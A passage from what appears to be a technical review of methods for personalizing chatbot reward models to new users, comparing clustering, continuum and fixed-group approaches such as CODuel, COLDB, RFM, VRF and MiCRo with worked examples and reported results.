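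Also, when the "new" option narrowly loses, MOLe discards the candidate and starts the next one from the initial weights, while the sizes of the existing networks keep growing. If each member of a community provides only moderate evidence, like the twenty newcomers in the earlier example, the "new" option could therefore lose every time, even though their combined evidence is overwhelming.

In tests where a simulated robot alternated between normal operation and a malfunction every 500 time steps, MOLe recognized both conditions and returned to the right network when an old condition came back. A single network that kept adapting forgot what it had learned. In one test with a six-legged robot, the single network did about as well as MOLe in the first 500 steps of normal walking but 200% worse in the last 500.

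On terrain with varying slopes, MOLe never opened a second network. The initial weights adapted so easily from one slope to another that one network was enough, and it performed well. The number of networks depended on what a single network could handle, even though uphill and downhill may look like separate conditions to a person. Similarly, a flexible reward model might serve two recognizable communities well without separating them.

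*Reconciling meta-learning and continual learning with online mixtures of tasks* (Jerfel, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) develops a similar method for image classification and curve fitting. The method opens a new group only when the group's probability exceeds a set threshold. This threshold gives developers a second control besides α. They could set it at 90%, for example, if needless groups did more harm than missed ones.

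### Starting together and cutting links

MOLe starts with one network and adds more, whereas *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) starts with all users in one group and splits it. A dueling bandit repeatedly shows a user two options and learns from which one they prefer. It tries to keep regret low, meaning the gap in reward between the best available option and the ones it showed. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and each user's reward for an option is a weighted sum of the option's features.

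Their algorithm, COLDB, represents users as points in a network and draws a link between every pair. Each time a user returns, it does the following:

1. Find everyone whom a chain of links connects to this user. These people form the user's current group.
2. Fit one set of preference weights to all the comparisons that the group has made.
3. Show the option that scores highest under those weights, along with a second option that scores well but would also provide new information.
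4. Record the choice, then estimate this user's own weights from their comparisons alone.
5. Cut the link to any other user whose own weights differ by more than a margin of error.

The margin is the sum of two allowances, one for each user, and each allowance roughly halves when that user makes four times as many comparisons. So COLDB treats users as alike until it has enough data to tell them apart, rather than opening a group for anyone who looks unusual. Newcomers benefit from other people's data right away, but they receive answers chosen for the average user until the links break.

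COLDB never restores a link. A single wrong cut usually does little harm, because the two users may still be connected through others. But if unlucky early comparisons lead COLDB to cut all of someone's links, that person stays alone. Connecting users through chains also makes it hard for a real group to separate. For 20 people to split from 180 others, COLDB must cut all 3,600 links between them. One person with few comparisons, and therefore a wide allowance, can stay linked to both sides and hold them together, and a service that keeps gaining users will always have such people.

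Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret that has two parts. The first covers the time needed to sort users into groups. It grows with the number of users and with 1/γ², where γ is the smallest distance between two groups' preference weights, so groups half as far apart take about four times as long to separate. The second covers the rounds after that and grows with the square root of the number of groups, regardless of the number of users. The proof assumes a fixed set of users, each equally likely to appear in any round.

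In the COLDB experiments, 200 users chose among 20 options at a time. COLDB had much lower regret than learning about each user separately, on both synthetic and MovieLens data, and it did better with two synthetic groups than with five. These results support sharing data within groups, but all 200 users were in the system from the start, so no new group arrived.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) later adapted COLDB to people who arrive once and then leave, linking each newcomer to all earlier users. In a simulation with two very different types of user, the adapted version's regret was 624 after 20 comparisons per user, hardly better than the 644 of a single model for everyone. With 80 comparisons per user and well-chosen settings, it found exactly two groups on average, and its regret was 865, against 2,489 for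 the single model. With looser settings, it still had everyone in one group after 160 comparisons per user. COLDB is therefore better suited to a service whose users keep returning than to one where most people rate only a few answers.

### Keeping room for users unlike any seen

CODuel, which Puech and colleagues published in October 2026, is the closest of these algorithms to what a chatbot would need. In its setting, a chatbot with no preference data serves people one after another. Each person asks a short series of questions, and for each question the system shows answers in two of six styles and records which one the person prefers. It estimates how much the person values each style and uses that estimate to choose which of six fixed instructions to give the chatbot, without retraining it.

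CODuel describes the population as a mixture of normal distributions over preference weights. Most of these components are learned from earlier users, and each has a center and a spread. One further component is broad. It is centered on having no preference and spreads equally in every direction, so it can accommodate someone unlike anyone seen so far. After n completed sessions, its weight is:

weight of the broad component = the larger of its fitted weight and α / (α + n)

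The second term is the CRP's probability of a new group. Puech and colleagues set α to 20, so the broad component keeps at least 50% of the weight after 20 sessions, 10% after 180, and 5.4% after 350. At 5.4%, the broad component must explain someone's choices 17.5 times as well as the learned components do to become the more likely explanation. Without the minimum, the fitted weight could fall to nearly zero once the known groups explained everyone well, and the system would be very slow to recognize a new kind of user.

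After each choice in a session, CODuel reweighs the components, much as in the previous section, and updates its estimate of the person's preferences within each one. It selects each pair of answers partly for how good they are likely to be and partly for what the person's choice between them would reveal.

When the session ends, CODuel updates the population:

1. Refit the components to all completed sessions with three rounds of a procedure similar to expectation–maximization.
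2. Find the session that the broad component explains better than any learned component does, by the widest margin. If there is one, create a new component from that person's estimated preferences.
3. Run three more rounds of fitting, which lets earlier users move to the new component.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if another session still fits badly, adding at most three components per session and keeping no more than 16.
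5. Remove any component whose members' probabilities add up to less than one person, unless it is the only one left.

CODuel keeps every completed session and sorts everyone again after each one, so it is not strictly a one-pass method and avoids the permanent mistakes of a greedy pass. If the twenty newcomers in the earlier example joined the wrong group, a later refit could move them once a better component existed. However, each refit has more sessions to process than the last. This is manageable for a few hundred people, but a service with millions would have to refit less often or use only a sample of its users.

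### The evidence gate

Learned groups can make things worse for someone who doesn't fit them. CODuel therefore runs a second learner alongside the first. This learner ignores other users and estimates each person's preferences from their own choices, starting from the broad component. Both learners predict every choice before the person makes it. For each session, CODuel adds up the logarithm of this ratio over all the choices:

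(probability the group-based learner gave to the choice) / (probability the individual learner gave to it)

A positive total means the learned groups helped predict that person. CODuel then averages the totals over all completed sessions. If there are at least eight sessions and the average is more than half a standard error above zero, the evidence gate opens and the group-based learner chooses the answers. Suppose that after 25 sessions the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 2. The standard error is 2/√25 = 0.4, so the threshold is 0.2 and the gate opens because the average exceeds it. If the average later fell to 0.1 with the same standard error, the gate would close and the individual learner would take over.

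Half a standard error is a lenient threshold. Puech and colleagues chose it because the advantage of the learned groups can be hard to see when both answers are good. A stricter threshold might leave useful groups unused.

The gate mattered when users had nothing in common. In a simulation where everyone's preferences were random, CODuel without its gate had 13% more regret than learning about each person separately. With the gate, the difference was within the noise. Every rival method that shared information between users had 48% to 207% more regret than individual learning. In a second test, Puech and colleagues shuffled the answer styles separately for each simulated student, so that students no longer shared any preference for a style. Here CODuel stayed within about 1% of individual learning with or without the gate.

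The gate helps protect against a population without useful groups, but it made little difference when users did share preferences. Removing it lowered regret by 1.5% in one of the three main tests and had no clear effect in the other two.

The gate protects a minority much less well, because the whole population shares one gate. Suppose the learned groups raise the total by 1 for 95% of users and lower it by 5 for the other 5%. The average change is still +0.7, so with a hundred sessions the gate would stay open, even though the groups serve the minority badly. The minority would have to rely on the broad component to detect them during their session. A separate gate for each person or group might help, but each gate would have far less data.

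### Tests on simulated students

To test CODuel, Puech and colleagues built TutorDuel, a set of mathematics questions with answers from six AI tutors. One tutor gives rigorous proofs, another works through examples, and a third asks leading questions. A language model simulated the students by reading a short profile and choosing between two answers. Each student asked 24 questions.

Each of the three main tests had 350 arrivals, with questions and students that the researchers had not used while designing CODuel. In the first, the students came from just eight handwritten profiles, such as a history graduate who learns by answering questions. In the second, called Composite, every student had a different combination of seven traits, including preferred length and tone. The third, Quirky, also gave each student two oddities, such as a dislike of numbered lists.

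The score is the percentage of avoidable regret that a method removes compared with showing two styles at random, so random pairs score 0. A score of 100 would require showing the two best styles for every question, including the first, which no learner could achieve. The table also includes a reference that picks the best preference weights for each student after seeing everything.

| Method | Eight profiles | Composite | Quirky |
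|---|---|---|---|
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| COLDB | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| CoLSTIM, which learns each student separately | 33 | 28 | 28 |
| CODuel's individual learner alone | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Best weights in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

CODuel removed 44–48% of the avoidable regret, compared with 33–38% for the best rival in each test. Its regret per student was 14–16% lower than its own individual learner's in the first quarter of arrivals and 27–31% lower in the last quarter. The benefits were uneven across the eight profiles, with scores ranging from 61 for the history graduate to 29 for a student retaking the course.

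Perfect knowledge of the old groups helped little with new students, and sometimes did harm. Puech and colleagues gave a reference system the exact preferences of the eight profiles from the design stage, so it only had to work out which profile each student followed. On new questions from those profiles, it scored 54, equal to CODuel. With new students, its score fell to 23 on the eight new profiles and 32–33 on the other two tests, while CODuel lost only 6 to 10 points. On the new profiles, the reference system did worse than learning about each student from scratch.

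The students were simulated, so these scores do not show that real students would be happier. As a check, two of the researchers guessed which answer the student in the profile would prefer in 204 comparisons. The model agreed with them 74% and 73% of the time, while they agreed with each other 70% of the time. The simulation was therefore about as good as another person at inferring preferences from a profile, but none of the judges was the kind of student described. CODuel also came first when a different language model simulated the students, scoring 53–59 against 40–45 for the best rival.

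### One broad group or several

Most of CODuel's advantage came from learning the population's overall preferences rather than from sorting people into groups. When Puech and colleagues removed everything it had learned about those preferences, regret rose by about 30%. When they replaced the mixture with a single normal distribution, which has one center and a learned spread, regret on the students used for design fell by 0.3%, well within the noise.

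For new students, a single distribution had 7.0% more regret than the mixture on the eight profiles, but 2.2% less on Composite and 2.4% less on Quirky. This fits how the students were made, since eight profiles form natural clusters, while 350 different combinations of traits are closer to a continuum. But the mixture had no advantage for the students used for design, who also came from eight profiles, possibly because the new profiles differed more from one another. Differences between profiles accounted for 50% of the variation in preferences among the new students, compared with 32% among those used for design.

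The spread of preferences mattered more than the number of groups. When Puech and colleagues assumed everyone was close to a single typical student, regret rose by 16% on the design students and by 9–30% on the new students. A system that has an estimate of how widely people's preferences vary, and in which directions, can adapt quickly to a newcomer without first assigning them to a group.

In a separate numerical simulation, where users followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and made 20 comparisons each, discrete groups did help a great deal. CODuel removed 76–85% of the individual learner's avoidable regret when there were two types of user, 33–64% when there were eight, and 24–28% when preferences formed a single cloud. But it also removed 52–58% when users had no distinct types and varied along just two shared directions. CODuel needs a pattern that many users share, but that pattern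 doesn't have to be a set of discrete groups.

The value of α also mattered less than in the previous section's experiments. Changing it from 20 to 5 or 50 moved the scores in the three main tests by at most one point. In CODuel, α only sets the minimum weight of the broad component, while the data determine when to add a learned one.

### A group that arrives late

All of these tests assume a stationary population. The students arrived in random order, so members of every profile were likely to appear early, while the broad component still had a large weight. Nobody tested what happens when a new kind of user first appears after 350 people have established the groups. In principle, CODuel could handle this, because the broad component would cover the first such person during their session, which could then seed a new component. But that person would start with a minimum weight of only 5.4%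 on the broad component and would have only 24 choices to overcome it.

The evidence gate would also react slowly. It averages over every completed session, so 20 bad sessions after 350 good ones might not close it. Puech and colleagues do not guarantee that learned groups will not harm a new user, and they exclude cases where preferences drift or the model of the population is wrong.

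## The case for placing each user on a continuum

The methods in the last two sections assign a newcomer to an existing group or create a new one. Other researchers doubt that people fall neatly into groups. One person may like short answers, want sources and dislike bullet points, while another shares only two of those tastes. On this view, a reward model should represent a newcomer with an unfamiliar mix of tastes as a new point on existing scales rather than as a new category.

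The case rests partly on how many groups a discrete model could need. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) simulates users who either like or dislike each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its share of adverbs. A model with one group for each possible kind of user would need 2^13 = 8,192 reward functions, and most groups would have very few members. A model that gives each user coordinates needs 13 numbers per person, and it can describe combinations that never appeared in training. Puech and colleagues' finding that a single normal distribution sometimes did as well as a mixture also fits this view.

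### Fitting only the weights

The model first learns a small set of reward features, also called basis rewards, each of which scores answers on one quality. Person u's reward for answer a to prompt x is a weighted sum of the features:

r_u(x, a) = w_u1 φ_1(x, a) + w_u2 φ_2(x, a) + … + w_ud φ_d(x, a)

Everyone shares the features φ, but each person has their own weights w. During training, the program learns the features and the raters' weights together, so the training data must record which comparisons came from the same rater. For a newcomer, the program freezes the features and fits only the weights. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, this fit is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a few numbers. It can't get stuck in a poor solution, as expectation–maximization can.

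For example, suppose the features are brevity and sources, and a newcomer judges 20 pairs. In ten of them, the answers differ only by one point of brevity, and the newcomer picks the shorter answer seven times. In the other ten, they differ only by one point on sources, and the newcomer picks the better-sourced answer nine times. The fitted weights are:

weight on brevity = ln(7 / 3) ≈ 0.85

weight on sources = ln(9 / 1) ≈ 2.20

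Suppose the newcomer must choose between a short answer without sources and a long one with them, and the two differ by one point on each feature. The reward gap in favor of the sourced answer is 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35, so the model predicts that the newcomer will pick it 79% of the time. The model can make this prediction even if the newcomer has never faced such a trade-off and no earlier user had the same weights.

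Twenty comparisons give only rough estimates, with standard errors of about 0.7 for brevity and 1.1 for sources. If the newcomer had picked the better-sourced answer all ten times, the best-fitting weight for sources would have been infinite. Practical systems therefore often pull the weights toward zero or the population average.

### From hidden vectors to reward features

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presented an early method of this kind for language models. Variational preference learning (VPL) represents each person with a hidden vector. A neural network called an encoder reads a few of the person's comparisons and outputs a normal distribution over this vector, and the reward model takes the vector as an extra input. Poddar and colleagues reported 10–25% better reward predictions than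 earlier methods. But as Barreto and colleagues point out, one of the language tests used the same four simulated raters for training and testing. That test measured predictions about new pairs of answers, not about new people.

Barreto and colleagues' own method, the reward-feature model (RFM), replaces the last layer of a language model with several outputs, one for each feature. They trained it on comparisons from 60 simulated raters. The program did not receive the 13 true properties and had to learn its own 32 features. They then tested it on 500 new simulated users:

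| Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy of RFM |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 90 | 79% |

A single reward model shared by all users scored 63%, so new users were better off with it until they had made somewhere between five and ten comparisons. Refitting its last layer for each new user also gave 63% after ten comparisons. This suggests that a model needs to tell raters apart during training to learn features on which they disagree.

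Barreto and colleagues drew the 500 new users' likes and dislikes from the same distribution as the raters', so these users were not an unseen group. In another test, they made likes more or less common among the raters than among the new users. Accuracy fell, but much less for RFM than for the shared model. All these users still cared about the same 13 properties.

A harder test used existing reward models in place of users, each reflecting the average preferences of some group of people. Barreto and colleagues trained RFM on all but one of them and adapted it to the remaining one with 50 comparisons. RFM matched or beat the shared model in most cases. The left-out model is closer to an unseen group, but reward models tend to agree with one another, so the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority.

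Barreto and colleagues also prove a probably approximately correct (PAC) bound, which limits how far a model's average error across the population can be from its error on the training data. For a given model, m raters and n comparisons per rater, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than:

(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

Errors range from 0 to 1. A measures how much the error varies between one person's comparisons, and B measures how much the average error varies between people. Extra comparisons from the same raters shrink only the term with A. Suppose A = 0.05, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. With 100 raters who make ten comparisons each, the bound is 0.048, and unlimited comparisons from the same 100 people would lower it only to 0.042. With 1,000 raters who make one comparison each, it is 0.022. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore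 recruit more people and ask each for fewer comparisons.

But the bound applies to the average error over the population that supplied the raters. A community that makes up 2% of this population could have the largest possible error and add only 0.02 to the average. The bound doesn't cover a community from outside the population.

### Blends of prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each person as a weighted blend of a few learned prototypes, with weights that can't be negative and must add up to 1. *PAL* also proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the number of comparisons a newcomer needs grows with the number of prototypes rather than with the much larger number of dimensions in which the model represents answers.

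Chen and colleagues tested PAL on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They took 31 annotators who were absent from training, randomly assigned about 70% of them to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones, and replaced the annotators' own choices with labels that matched the assigned preference. After ten comparisons from each of these users, PAL predicted 91.6% of the relabeled choices, while the previous best method, which treats all unseen users alike, predicted 55.3%. This is the paper's headline result, but both preferences were already in the training data and PAL had two prototypes, so it only had to work out which of two known groups each person belonged to.

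PAL did much worse on annotators' real choices. In later tests on summaries from the same source, it correctly predicted 59–61% of unseen users' choices, almost exactly the same share as a single reward model. Those tests used a different language model and fewer training comparisons, so the relabeling may not explain the whole difference.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) report the later tests in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. Their method, variational reward factorization (VRF), also uses an encoder to turn a person's comparisons into a normal distribution. It then compares this distribution with a set of shared distributions, one for each reward feature, and gives the most weight to the features whose distributions are nearest. When the features with substantial weight disagree about a pair of answers, VRF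 makes a less confident prediction. VRF calculates a new user's weights in about 0.6 milliseconds, while methods that fit them step by step take 83–114 milliseconds.

Lee and colleagues tested VRF on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries. VRF correctly predicted 61.6% of unseen users' choices, compared with 60.2% for a single reward model. The gain was larger for simulated users with very diverse preferences, where VRF predicted 95.1% of choices and the single model predicted 90.5%.

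For each dataset, Lee and colleagues divided one pool of users into equal halves, one seen and one unseen. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which presents another method for adapting to new users, also splits its users this way. Lee and colleagues found that the two halves of PRISM relied on much the same features. They take this as a sign that the features generalize, but it also suggests that the unseen half contained no large new group.

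### A group from outside the training population

Sun and colleagues went further and tested their method, in-context reward adaptation, on a population the model had not seen. The method feeds a newcomer's comparisons into a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which predicts the newcomer's next choice without refitting. They trained the transformer on simulated people whose preference weights came from two clusters, then tested it on people from a third. Accuracy fell from 94% to 78% for a one-layer transformer and from 93% to 69% for GPT-2, a small language model.

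Response times closed most of this gap. Sun and colleagues assume that people choose faster when their preference is stronger, so response times show the strength of a preference, which a single choice does not. With simulated response times, accuracy on the third cluster rose to 89% for the one-layer transformer and 88% for GPT-2. They also used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, and treated a few of them as a new type. With 16 example choices, response times raised accuracy on those few from 63% to 71%.

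Sun and colleagues overstate their result when they call adaptation from choices alone "fundamentally impossible." Their theorem covers only a one-layer transformer with a simplified attention mechanism, which turns choices into weights by a fixed linear rule. Logistic regression on the same choices would recover a newcomer's weights, given enough data and pairs that differed along every feature.

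The new cluster is the clearest example of an unseen group in these studies, but only its feature weights were new. Everyone shared the same features, which the model received in advance.

### Whether personal weights help with real choices

VRF's gain of 1.4 points on PRISM could come from better weights for each person or from a better shared model. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by writing each person's weights as a population average plus a personal deviation. Setting the deviations to zero shows how much they contribute.

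Removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points in a test on 200 users from Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. These users had a median of 225 comparisons each. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, preferences fitted to a randomly chosen person predicted a user's choices about as well as preferences fitted to that user.

The results were no better for unseen users. Eldagla and colleagues trained their model on 140 people and adapted it to another 60, using between 5 and 50 comparisons from each. Personal deviations never improved on the population average, and with five comparisons they lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The population average did 2.9 points better than the original reward model on these 60 people. A method can therefore get better at predicting unseen users' choices without learning anything about them as individuals.

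Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposing preferences in the PRISM data to check that their method could find personal preferences. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method had enough data to find strong differences. They caution that it may miss weaker differences, or ones that their single underlying reward model represents differently. The result is no more encouraging for methods that use groups, since group membership is a coarser way of assigning weights, although a group's members can pool their data.

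They also found that a formatting bug had inflated the published accuracy of LoRe, a 2025 method that also uses weighted sums. LoRe's software stored each chosen answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. Fixing the bug lowered accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model that LoRe started from.

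### Preferences that the features leave out

The main objection to the continuum, which also applies to models that create new groups, is that a weighted sum can produce only combinations of the learned features. If someone cares about a quality that no combination of those features captures, the program still returns the best weights it can find and gives no warning.

Suppose the features are again brevity and sources, but a newcomer cares only about plain language and picks the plainer answer 90% of the time. In the pairs this person sees, the plainer answer is also the longer one 80% of the time, and sources make no difference. They pick the longer answer at this rate:

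0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The model gives brevity a weight of ln(0.26 / 0.74), or about −1.05, so it represents this person as liking long answers. A chatbot trained on this reward would favor long answers even when they were full of jargon. Yet the model predicts 74% of the person's choices correctly, well above the 62% that VRF achieved for real people on PRISM, so judged by accuracy it would seem to fit this person unusually well.

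PAL is more restricted because a blend can't go beyond its prototypes. If every prototype prefers long answers, no blend can describe someone who prefers short ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalize to people outside this range. Negative weights solve part of the problem, since they can reverse a known feature but can't supply a missing one. In a simulation by Eldagla and colleagues with a single feature, their method, which allows negative weights, was right 89% of the time, while LoRe, which doesn't, was right 51% of the time.

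### Uncertainty and poor fit as alarms

Defenders of the continuum can reply that a good system would notice its own uncertainty. VRF estimates uncertainty for each person, but its formula makes it a poor alarm for missing features. Each comparison i produces an estimate of the person's position with variance s_i², and VRF combines them like this:

combined variance = 1 / (1/s_1² + 1/s_2² + … + 1/s_n²)

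Each new comparison lowers the combined variance, even if it conflicts with the earlier ones. If every s_i² is 1, the variance after 25 comparisons is 0.04, whether or not the features fit the person. If the encoder assigned a larger variance to unusual comparisons, the combined variance would still fall, but more slowly.

The way VRF assigns weights can hide how unusual a person is. In a simplified version, two features sit at 0 and 1 on a line, and each one's weight is proportional to exp(−squared distance). A person at 0.5 gets equal weights. A person at 10 is far from both features, with squared distances of 100 and 81, but the nearer one still gets more than 99.9999% of the weight. VRF makes its predictions less confident only when several features share the weight, so it would not lower its confidence for this person. Training discourages the encoder from placing people so far out,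 but an unusual person would then appear among familiar users.

VRF's uncertainty estimates are still useful when a person has made few comparisons or has varied tastes. On PRISM, its average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for a single reward model. But the test used people from the training population, so it does not measure how VRF would handle a missing feature.

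Another possible warning sign is a poor fit between the model's predictions and a user's choices. This would miss the person who wants plain language, since the model predicts that they will pick the longer answer 74% of the time and they do. Even a complete failure of prediction is hard to detect from a few comparisons. Lee and colleagues tested VRF on about nine comparisons per PRISM user. If the model is right 62% of the time for a typical user, its accuracy over nine comparisons has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If it predicted someone's choices no better than chance, its expected accuracy for them would be 12 points lower, which is less than one standard deviation.

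Comparing many people's choices on the same pairs would work better. Suppose 100 newcomers who want plain language all judge a pair in which the longer answer is full of jargon. The model predicts that about 74 of them, give or take 4, will pick the longer answer, but only about 10 do. If the model is missing a feature, errors like this will be concentrated on certain pairs rather than scattered across many, as they would be with random noise. Chatbot users mostly ask their own questions, so developers would have to show some of the same pairs to many users or find a way to recognize similar pairs.

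### Letting the number of features grow

When unexpected choices keep occurring on the same kinds of pairs, the system could add a feature. The Indian buffet process (IBP) is a prior for models in which the number of features can grow. According to *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods* (2014), it plays the same role for features as the Chinese restaurant process does for groups. In the IBP, each customer can take several dishes, whereas the Chinese restaurant process seats each customer at one table. Here the customers are users and the dishes are reward features, and a user takes a dish if that feature matters to them.

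*Distance Dependent Infinite Latent Feature Models* (2011) describes a version in which the first customer takes a random number of dishes, with an average of α. *Poisson Latent Feature Calculus for Generalized Indian Buffet Processes* (2014) explains that the i-th customer takes each existing dish with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it. That customer also adds an average of α/i new dishes.

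Suppose α = 1 and 600 of the first 999 users care about sources. The next user has a 60% prior probability of caring about sources too, and adds an average of 0.001 new features. A million users would have about 14 features in expectation, the same as the expected number of groups under the Chinese restaurant process. But because each user can have any combination of features, 14 features allow 2^14 = 16,384 kinds of user.

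The calculation for adding a feature is like the one for opening a group, but much harder. A new group needs only new weights on existing features, whereas a new feature is a new way of scoring text, and the model has to average over all the forms it might take. If the prior allows too many forms, some feature will explain almost any set of choices. LoRe illustrates this danger in Eldagla and colleagues' tests on Community Alignment, where it fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons but predicted only 61% of new ones. A new feature should therefore explain many people's choices before the system relies on it, so a small community might wait a long time for one.

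*The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process* (2012) describes a 2006 study that inferred the number of features and their weights from people's choices. The study combined the IBP with elimination by aspects, a model in which people choose by ruling out options that lack some feature. The combined model did better than previous models, but its features described the options, not differences between the people choosing.

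Chen and colleagues leave adding new prototypes to future work. Barreto and colleagues note that developers can easily add handcrafted features to RFM, such as a score for factual accuracy. A plain-language score would help the newcomer in the example, but the developers would first have to discover that the person wanted plain language.

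## The case for a small, fixed set of groups

Developers who add features by hand control what a reward model can represent. The third approach, fixing a small set of groups before launch, gives them the same control over groups. The model fits many users less closely, but the company can test the groups before use, explain them to the public and audit them afterward.

### Why a short list is easier to check

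*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest version of this argument, using the example of powered exoskeletons, which people wear on their legs to help them walk. The US Food and Drug Administration requires software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for medical models. A company that trained a separate controller for every patient would face a heavy validation burden, while three or five controllers would be manageable. In PREC, the paper's proposed method, the company sets the number of groups and can choose fewer where regulation is stricter.

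Similar arithmetic applies to chatbots. Suppose a reward model predicts about 75% of choices correctly. Measuring its accuracy for each group to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 800 comparisons per group. Five groups would need about 4,000 comparisons, the 26 groups that Caron and colleagues found among Irish applicants would need about 21,000, and a million personal reward functions would need about 800 million. A company would also have to check whether each reward function encourages flattery or dangerous advice.

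Users can benefit from a short list too. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, recommend letting people see their group, change it or opt out of personalization. That is easier with a group called "prefers short answers" than with a list of 32 numbers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* also argues that a small set of reward functions limits the echo chambers that extreme personalization can create.

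However, a fixed number of groups does not guarantee any of this. If a company retrains its five reward functions every night, yesterday's tests may no longer apply. A system that opens new groups can still be safe to test if it holds each one back until someone has checked it. CODuel's groups of users can also grow, but it only ever gives the chatbot one of six fixed instructions, so a company could test all six in advance.

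### How developers fix the groups

The simplest method uses labels that already exist, such as a user's country or profession. But labels can be poor substitutes for preferences. In an experiment on book reviews, Wang and colleagues had no information about the reviewers, so they used the star rating as the group. The same person could belong to the five-star group for one book and the one-star group for another.

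Another method, k-means clustering, represents each user as a list of numbers, which can describe demographics or behavior. It places K centers among the users, assigns each user to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its users, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Wang and colleagues clustered MovieLens users by age, gender and occupation, and music listeners by the songs they had played. *CARD* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters people by their past writing and assigns each new user to an existing cluster.

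Developers often choose K with the silhouette score. For each user, it compares a, the average distance to members of the same group, with b, the average distance to members of the nearest other group:

silhouette score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A score near 1 means the user fits well in their group, and a score near 0 means they are on the border between two. The developer tries several values of K and keeps the one with the highest average score.

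In *One Size, Many Fits*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose K this way for advertising images on a large shopping platform. They criticize using the same groups for every product, because men and women preferred different smartphone images, while preferences for shoe images divided more clearly by age. They therefore cluster users separately for each product, with at most five groups. In a one-week live test on 10,000 products, customers clicked on images made for their group 1.54% of the time, compared with 1.51% for the best method that ignored groups. This evidence comes from real customers, but clicking on an advertisement is different from judging a chatbot's answer. Although each product has only a few groups, the full dataset has 610,172, far too many for anyone to inspect.

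A third method fits a mixture model with a preset number of reward heads. These are small output layers that share one language model but calculate different rewards.

### What the irreducible-error theorem proves

The theoretical case for several heads is the irreducible error that Shen and colleagues proved for a single Bradley–Terry model. Their proof divides the model's average loss into two parts. One comes from the randomness in people's own choices. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each group's true choice rates and the model's prediction, which no single reward function can reduce to zero if the groups differ. For a single pair of answers, the second part has this lower bound:

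extra loss ≥ 2 × ρ × K × (variance of the K groups' choice rates)

Here ρ is the share of the smallest group. Shen and colleagues write the variance in terms of reward gaps, but this version uses choice rates because reward gaps would make the bound too high in the example below.

In the earlier example, 70% of users pick short answers 90% of the time and the rest do so 10% of the time. The variance of the two rates is 0.16, so the bound is 2 × 0.3 × 2 × 0.16 ≈ 0.19. The single model's loss is 0.641, while a model given each user's group would have a loss of 0.325, so the extra loss is 0.316.

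But a mixture model doesn't automatically remove that extra loss. If it knows only the sizes of the two groups, it predicts a 66% chance of a short answer for everyone, and its loss on this pair is also 0.641. The heads help only if the prompt, the user's history or some other clue indicates which head to use. The bound is also weak for small groups. If the second group made up 1% of users, it would fall to 0.006. The theorem is a reason to distinguish groups, but it doesn't favor a fixed list over a growing one.

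### Reward heads that specialize

MiCRo, the method Shen and colleagues built, learns how to weight its heads in two stages. It first trains the heads together with a router, a small network that takes the prompt as input and gives each head a weight. It then adds a written description of what the user wants, such as clear and easy-to-follow instructions, and adjusts the router on 50 examples for each criterion, giving more weight to heads that predict those examples well.

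Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo on HelpSteer2 and RPR, two datasets with separate judgments for criteria such as verbosity, humor and factual accuracy. The heads specialized in different criteria. On RPR, one head picked the clearer answer every time but the funnier answer only 35% of the time, while another picked the clearer answer 28% of the time and the funnier one 95% of the time. With the written descriptions, MiCRo was right on 82.2% of RPR comparisons, compared with 65.9% for a single reward model. On HelpSteer2, MiCRo scored 78.3% and the single model 76.3%.

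The large gain on RPR seems to depend on a weak baseline. When Shen and colleagues trained both models on a much larger general dataset, MiCRo scored 81.1% on RPR and the single model scored 80.0%. The experiments also tested criteria rather than groups of people. The router received a description of the criterion that mattered, but a newcomer to a chatbot may not be able to describe what they want.

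On RPR, accuracy was lower with one or five heads, then stayed fairly stable as the number rose, because the router gave redundant heads little weight. With more heads, however, the router needed more examples to choose among them. A developer who is unsure how many to use could therefore start with too many and remove those that make nearly identical predictions. Shen and colleagues warn that a head may learn harmful preferences, and they call for safety audits. The training procedure doesn't label the heads, so auditors would first have to find out what each remaining head rewards.

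### Whether the groups have to be right

Wang and colleagues tested directly whether the quality of the groups matters. Their method, P-GRPO, changes how developers train the chatbot rather than the reward model. The standard procedure, GRPO, generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards for that prompt. P-GRPO instead compares each reward with the past average for the user's group:

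advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

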